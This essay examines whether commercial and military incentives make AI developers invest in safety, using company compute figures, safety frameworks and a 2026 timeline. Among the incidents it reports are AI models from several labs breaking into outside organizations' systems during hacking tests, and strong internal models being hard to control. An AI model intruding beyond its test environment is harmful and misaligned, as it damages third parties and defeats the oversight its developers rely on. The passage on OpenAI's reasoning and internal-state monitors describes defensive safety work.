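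Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", and Trump used similar words a year later. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's leaders have a particular reason to want weapons that follow orders, because the People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party and its first duty is to keep the Party in power. A weapon that didn't follow orders would threaten the Party's hold on power as well as the soldiers nearby.

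Chinese military experts have also written openly about unreliable AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University studied 59 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts worried about poor data, weak networks, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. They were writing for colleagues in China, so they had little reason to exaggerate their concerns for foreigners.

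But China's leaders also want speed. At the Party congress in 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Scharre notes that some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", in which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. The PLA has also complained for years of commanders who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, and Xi has removed many senior generals. A leader who doubts his officers may want a machine that follows orders, even if it is not yet reliable.

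China's diplomacy on autonomous weapons commits it to less than it seems to. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it proposed banning only weapons that combine five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. The ban would still allow a weapon that chose its own targets but had an off switch.

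China's armed forces seem to have much the same interest as America's in keeping control of their AI, and to feel much the same pressure to move quickly. Their practice is harder to judge, because GAO can interview American officials and publish how many safety jobs are unfilled, but no Chinese auditor does this for the PLA.

### Paying for alignment research from the defense budget

Defense ministries could fund alignment research themselves. They have large budgets, need systems that obey, and don't have to earn the money back from customers. They also expect intelligent enemies to attack their systems, so they have a reason to fix faults that appear only under deliberate pressure and that ordinary customers may never see.

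Trump's June memorandum already tells national security agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" to pursue a given set of objectives. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct the system. Together these cover much of what alignment researchers work on. But the memorandum sets no amount or deadline for this research, while it gives officials 120 days to speed up purchases of new models.

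Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making its models reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but said during the dispute that the Pentagon had not accepted. A better opportunity may come from a committee that Congress created to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including AGI. According to LawAI, the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, on how to evaluate such systems and reduce their risks.

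Defense ministries could gain by sharing some of their safety research with rivals. If a Chinese drone swarm attacks an American ship by mistake, Americans die and a war may follow. In 1962 American officials publicly described the locks they were adding to nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would add them too. Alignment methods are harder to share, because a method that makes a rival's weapons do what their operators intend also makes them more useful. A ministry is likely to classify research that makes weapons both safer and more useful, and civilian developers would then learn nothing from it.

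Military research would help civilians when their interests match the army's. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank wastes a missile and kills the passengers, so the army has a reason to fix the error. But an obedient weapon can still hit a school if the person choosing the target is wrong about the building. It can also destroy the right target along with everyone living next door. An army might even pay to remove a model's tendency to refuse orders, though that tendency could make a crowd of protesters safer.

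Military AI that follows orders can still cause escalation. Suppose each of two rival countries has a warning system that falsely reports an attack once every 1,000 days. If officers check every alarm and catch 99% of the false ones, the chance that either country strikes by accident is about 0.7% a year. If both countries let machines respond immediately, the chance is about 50%, even though every machine follows its instructions. Stock exchanges had a similar problem with automated trading, and regulators made them halt trading when prices moved too fast, but no regulator can order two rival armies to pause.

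Horowitz is less worried about rogue weapons than about senior leaders who trust AI too much. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System already combines intelligence about enemy forces for commanders, and such tools may give increasingly specific advice. Soldiers in the field have training and standard procedures to stop them from relying on a machine blindly, but these don't necessarily apply to a defense secretary or a president. Better alignment could make this worse, because people check a system less often when it is usually right.

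## What AI companies have spent and done

American auditors can count the Pentagon's unfilled safety jobs, but AI companies decide what to reveal about their safety work, and until 2026 they revealed very little. Then several of their models broke into other organizations' computers. Some companies have since published figures or slowed down, so outsiders can begin to judge how much they were spending on safety before the accidents and whether the accidents made them spend more.

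### Six percent of research computing

About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026.

News reports agree on this figure but disagree about what a second one, 12%, measures. Soni and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* report it as the share of computing for AI-run research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-run research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, combines the two numbers into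 a range of 6% to 12%. On either reading of the 12% figure, safety's share of all research computing is 6%.

Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. If such work took 10% of the computing, counting half of it as safety would raise the share from 6% to 11%. Business Today notes that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on computing.

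The share of computing that a company reports using for safety also depends on what it counts as safety and which total it divides by. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use all their computing and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing to make models more capable, 4% for other research and 4% for filters that catch dangerous uses. Most of the rest serves customers. If all the other research is safety work, the company could truthfully report that safety takes 4% of its total computing, 6% of its research computing, or 8% of its total computing if it counts the filters as safety.

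An auditor would also need a rule for deciding what counts as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose including doubtful cases, since companies could otherwise relabel their activities to escape a limit. Anthropic's method also tends to include them, but Anthropic did the classifying itself. The company plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

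The sample week, July 13 to July 20, ended the day before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and ten days before Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own model. The 6% is therefore a fairly good baseline for what Anthropic spent before the accidents, and a later figure measured the same way would show whether its priorities had changed. The 6% is also close to the 5% that Gan assumed for safety research in the model of three racing companies.

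### Counting people

In March 2026, a Bloomberg columnist asked the leading AI companies how many people they employed on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. According to the column, which Mint republished, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and counted generously. It included people on temporary fellowships and some who had reported faults for a reward.

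OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said safety was part of every key team's work, and that the estimate of 119 safety staff there "materially understates" the true number. Glass.ai could easily have missed people whose job titles don't refer to safety. Even if it missed two out of every three, the share would still be only about 10%.

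Headcount is also a poor guide to influence. According to the same column, one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that Anthropic uses to shape its model's behavior. AI agents also now do much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported 3.1 workdays by agents for every workday by a human, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. A safety team of 20 people with plenty of computing may now achieve more than a team of 100 without it, so computing is becoming a better measure than headcount.

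*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a third measure, the share of each company's publications that are about safety. Its author doubts that this share is closely related to what really matters. A company that published its safety research and kept its most profitable discoveries secret would look far more devoted to safety than it was.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Within a year, both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

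Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Its sources said the company turned down the team's requests for computing power. Bob McGrew, a vice president, told the team when requests were refused, and other executives took part in the decisions. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

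OpenAI's promise was also smaller than it sounds, because the 20% applied only to the computing the company had in 2023. If its computing then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. Anthropic's 6% in 2026 could therefore be a larger commitment than OpenAI's 20% would have become.

OpenAI had put its reputation behind the promise, but outsiders did not learn that the company had broken it until staff left and talked to reporters. Customers had no way to notice, and ChatGPT kept growing.

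### Promises that depend on rivals

Most frontier AI companies also publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the other company's. It also said an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

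Anthropic's framework used to contain a firmer promise, which Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute summarized as a promise to stop building if the company's models became too capable for it to control. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework with a version that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

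These are the reasons a company in a race model would give. There is a case for dropping a promise that the company expects to break, because governments might otherwise rely on it. But promises that depend on rivals let one careless company lower the standard for the others. If three companies rate 9 out of 10 for their safeguards, and each promises only to stay a point above the least careful company, a newcomer that rates 3 allows all three to fall to 4. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent a fall that steep, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the condition.

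Both changes came before the break-ins of 2026, when the pressure came mainly from competitors. The accidents added pressure in the other direction.

### The break-ins of 2026

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists most of the accidents. The table adds the main responses.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems |
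| July 30 | Anthropic says its model Claude broke into three organizations |
| August 5 | Meta's model Muse breaks into another company |
| August | OpenAI pauses some of its training for two weeks |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for the industry to slow down |
| September 18 | Google says its model Gemini broke into three companies in May |
| September 28 | OpenAI halts the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
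| November 30 | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks |

Most of this happened while developers or their contractors were testing how well the models could hack. The victims bore most of the direct damage, but the developers had reason to fear embarrassment, regulation and a much worse accident next time.

They could also go a long time without facing even that consequence. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, they had gone unnoticed for months. Google disclosed the May break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Meta blamed a configuration mistake during tests by Irregular, a security startup. A company has to notice an accident to learn to be careful from it, and customers can leave over an accident only if somebody makes it public.

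Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI's announcement, which made that accident difficult to keep quiet. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, including some of the most senior, then signed a statement warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

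### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI is the clearest example of an accident leading a company to spend more on safety. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for the ones that work. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It said that a more capable model is more dangerous to build and test, even inside the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

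The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI built monitors that read a model's written reasoning and other software that watches its internal state. If either finds something suspicious, an automated investigator looks into it and can alert staff, ideally within 30 minutes. If staff can't clear up the problem in that time, the run stops.

This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output. This figure is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023. If the monitored work takes a quarter of OpenAI's computing, monitoring uses 5% of the total, but OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. It said it would not pass the cost on to customers. In remarks quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Altman said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment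 research and monitoring, but that statement includes no figure that anyone can check.

Altman called the Hugging Face accident the "biggest single redirection" in the company's safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Test results also contributed to the change. On August 7, the unreleased model Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without help. OpenAI might have slowed down because of these results alone, though the accident had made the danger much easier to believe in.

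OpenAI's framework seems to have worked here, because a limit the company had already set was part of why it stopped. OpenAI then announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. The rewrite could make the limits stricter or looser. NASA's managers had also revised which problems they would accept after seeing them happen. Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, considers the next version a bigger test than the pause, since it will show whether the emergency safeguards become permanent.

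The pause slowed OpenAI's research much less than it reduced use of the model OpenAI had restricted. Constantin reports that computing for that model fell by 59.2%, but other models absorbed about 85% of the drop, so the net reduction was only about 9% of what the restricted model had been using. Moving work to better-understood models may well have made it safer.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for going further in *An Alien Mind* (2026). According to Constantin's summary, he thinks no company should keep scaling up its models at maximum speed. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said its strength and duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. The effort lasted at least into late September, when OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and the company halted its rollout.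 By then it had lasted two months, a short time compared with the five years between BP's two disasters.

Altman's account of these decisions poses a problem for the argument from self-interest. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. He also imagined telling investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now", but that OpenAI would make it for the good of humanity. If he means it, he is promising to act against investors' interest when following it would lead to disaster.

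A long pause would be expensive for OpenAI. In its newsletter, OpenAI describes its business as a flywheel: better models bring in more users and revenue, and the revenue pays for the computing to build better models. The company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. The more OpenAI owes its investors and suppliers, the harder it will be for Altman to put safety first, even if he intends to.

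### Anthropic's delay

When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic, which had already disclosed break-ins by its own model, argued that it didn't need to slow down as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page report on its risks. Within weeks, however, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia answered that companies would set a safe pace on their own, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said companies should rely on independent evaluators.

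On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would act alone. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. According to a CNN report that Scripps News carried, Anthropic is using the time to move technical employees to security, safety and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones.

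Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The break-ins probably influenced him, even if no single one prompted the decision, and the speed of the research may have too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The Associated Press reported both points in a story carried by WPXI.

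If METR is right, six weeks of work now achieves about as much as 12 weeks did in late 2025, so Anthropic is giving up more progress with this delay than it would have then. But a company that works twice as fast for 46 weeks still makes about 77% more progress than it did in the previous 52 weeks, and the delay applies only to the first stage of training one model.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises have not reliably predicted what the companies would do. Anthropic's February framework no longer promised a halt, but nine months later the company delayed a model. OpenAI promised its safety team a fifth of its computing power and did not deliver it.

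The delay is also weak evidence about what a purely selfish company would do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety among the goals the company measures itself against. Many of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety. They might have delayed the model even if they expected to lose money, and Amodei described the delays to Anthropic's releases as "costly".

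### One day on the stock market

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. At a market value of around $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $200 billion. The gain would support the argument from self-interest if investors were rewarding the company's caution, but they may have had other reasons to buy.

They probably didn't. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, only six trading days before the announcement. Economists doing an event study need a much longer record to estimate how much a share price normally moves. Those six days were also unusually volatile, with Anthropic's value reaching $2 trillion on the first day and then falling by about a third. Economists would also have to subtract the effect of whatever moved other AI shares on the day of the announcement.

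Even if the essay caused the rise, it contained much more than the delay. Investors could have welcomed the prospect of rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors, or concluded that a company willing to wait must have a comfortable lead. The rise could also disappear within days, as car makers' losses after a recall did in Marcus and Bromiley's study. At most, the rise on November 30 suggests that a short delay need not cause a panic.

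Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes pressure in the other direction that will last longer. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. Frontier AI companies have to earn a profit on that spending, which means staying ahead of rivals and of cheaper models that anyone can download. Shareholders who accept one six-week delay might not accept two more.

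Anthropic's share prospectus lists existential risks to humanity among the company's risk factors. This may give the company a little protection if shareholders sue over a delayed model, because they will find it harder to claim they weren't warned. But companies list risks mainly because they can be sued for hiding them, and describing a danger to investors does not commit a company to spend anything on reducing it.

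### What employees know and what they can do

Many employees of AI companies are worried, and they see tests that customers and investors do not. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, left in February and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". OpenAI lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers in the summer, according to The Next Web. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, because satisfied employees seldom write publicly about leaving.

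In late November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back releases too, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

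Withholding a finished model costs a company revenue, so it is a real investment in safety. But it does little to prevent accidents like those of 2026, because those models escaped from internal tests. It also lets the company use the model to speed up its own research while outsiders cannot find the model's faults. Barak had the same worry about a monopolist.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and if their account is right, the dismissals are more direct evidence against relying on a company's own judgment. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with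 METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had asked METR to help assess its models' behavior after the Hugging Face accident.

Outsiders can't tell who was right without seeing the messages. A company that holds dangerous secrets needs rules about who may share them, and safety researchers can break those rules like anyone else. But either way, an employee who finds a fault and isn't sure whether they may tell an outside evaluator now has a strong reason to say nothing.

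Employees can hurt a company that neglects safety by leaving, because few people can do this work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* points out that some of OpenAI's former safety researchers founded Anthropic and turned it into OpenAI's biggest competitor. When The New Yorker asked why so many safety researchers had left, Altman answered that "my vibes don't really fit" with traditional AI safety. The departure of Anthropic's founders was an enormous loss in hindsight, but OpenAI still lost Leike's team a few years later.

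Employees who stay can also change decisions, as the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra seem to have done. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, told Mills that current employees still invite him to speak and keep asking whether they should stop. Employees have the most influence when the company badly needs them, and may have less once AI does most of the research.

### Who would gain from binding rules

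Amodei doesn't think Anthropic's restraint is enough, and has asked the government to restrain all AI companies. He wants mandatory tests by public agencies or by testers they license, and evaluators inside each company with as much access as employees. He also wants the government to block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability unless safety has kept up. Anthropic had supported state laws that require companies to publish their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

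Critics suspect that these rules would mostly protect Anthropic. According to an analysis on the website of Fudan University in Shanghai, the company called for a slowdown while preparing to sell its shares, which led observers to see the safety campaign as a way to raise its value. The timing of the delay doesn't fit this suspicion well, because Anthropic announced it 11 days after raising $81 billion. But its founders and employees presumably still own many shares, so they gain when the price rises.

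The effect on competitors depends on the rule. Mandatory tests that cost $50 million a year would be trivial for Anthropic but ruinous for a startup with $100 million. A general speed limit would also favor the leader, because a three-month lead becomes six months when everyone works at half speed. A cap on model capability would instead favor the leader's competitors, because the leader reaches the cap first and has to wait while others catch up. Startups with weaker models may never reach the cap at all.

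Amodei asks for limits of this last kind, accepting a burden that falls on Anthropic early. This makes it more believable that he wants relief from the race. But he rejects a complete stop, calling it "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic is better evidence for the critics. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the federal bill it was based on. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Replacing many state rules with one federal rule saves every AI company money, but the public gains only if the federal rule is strong enough to make up for the state rules it replaces. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial cost.

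### Companies that have done less

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in how much they have disclosed and how publicly they have slowed down. Meta and Google would be a better test of what commercial self-interest does alone, because they are ordinary companies with large businesses outside AI, but their record is thinner. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta, which was speeding up at the time. Google waited four months to disclose its May break-ins, and xAI did not reply to questions about its safety staff.

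In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded eight companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got grades in the D range. The grades depend partly on how much a company publishes, so a secretive company could get a lower grade than its practices deserve. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed a set of voluntary safety commitments a year earlier, but outsiders have had little way to check what effect these have had.

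The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025. The code asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and follow it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it is obeying EU law, so the law gives companies a self-interested reason to sign.

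Trailing companies have some good reasons to spend less on safety. Their models are less capable, so they can do less damage, and a small company can't afford hundreds of safety researchers. These companies may also be cutting safety to stay in the race, as weak teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Many of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, let anyone download some of their models. Once a model runs on somebody else's computers, its developer can't monitor, stop or repair it, and avoids the kind of monitoring bill that OpenAI now pays.

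Transformer expects China's government to tighten its rules on such releases, because it faces the same dangers as the United States. It may have little time to do so, since Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, by about the middle of 2027 Chinese developers will have models as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.
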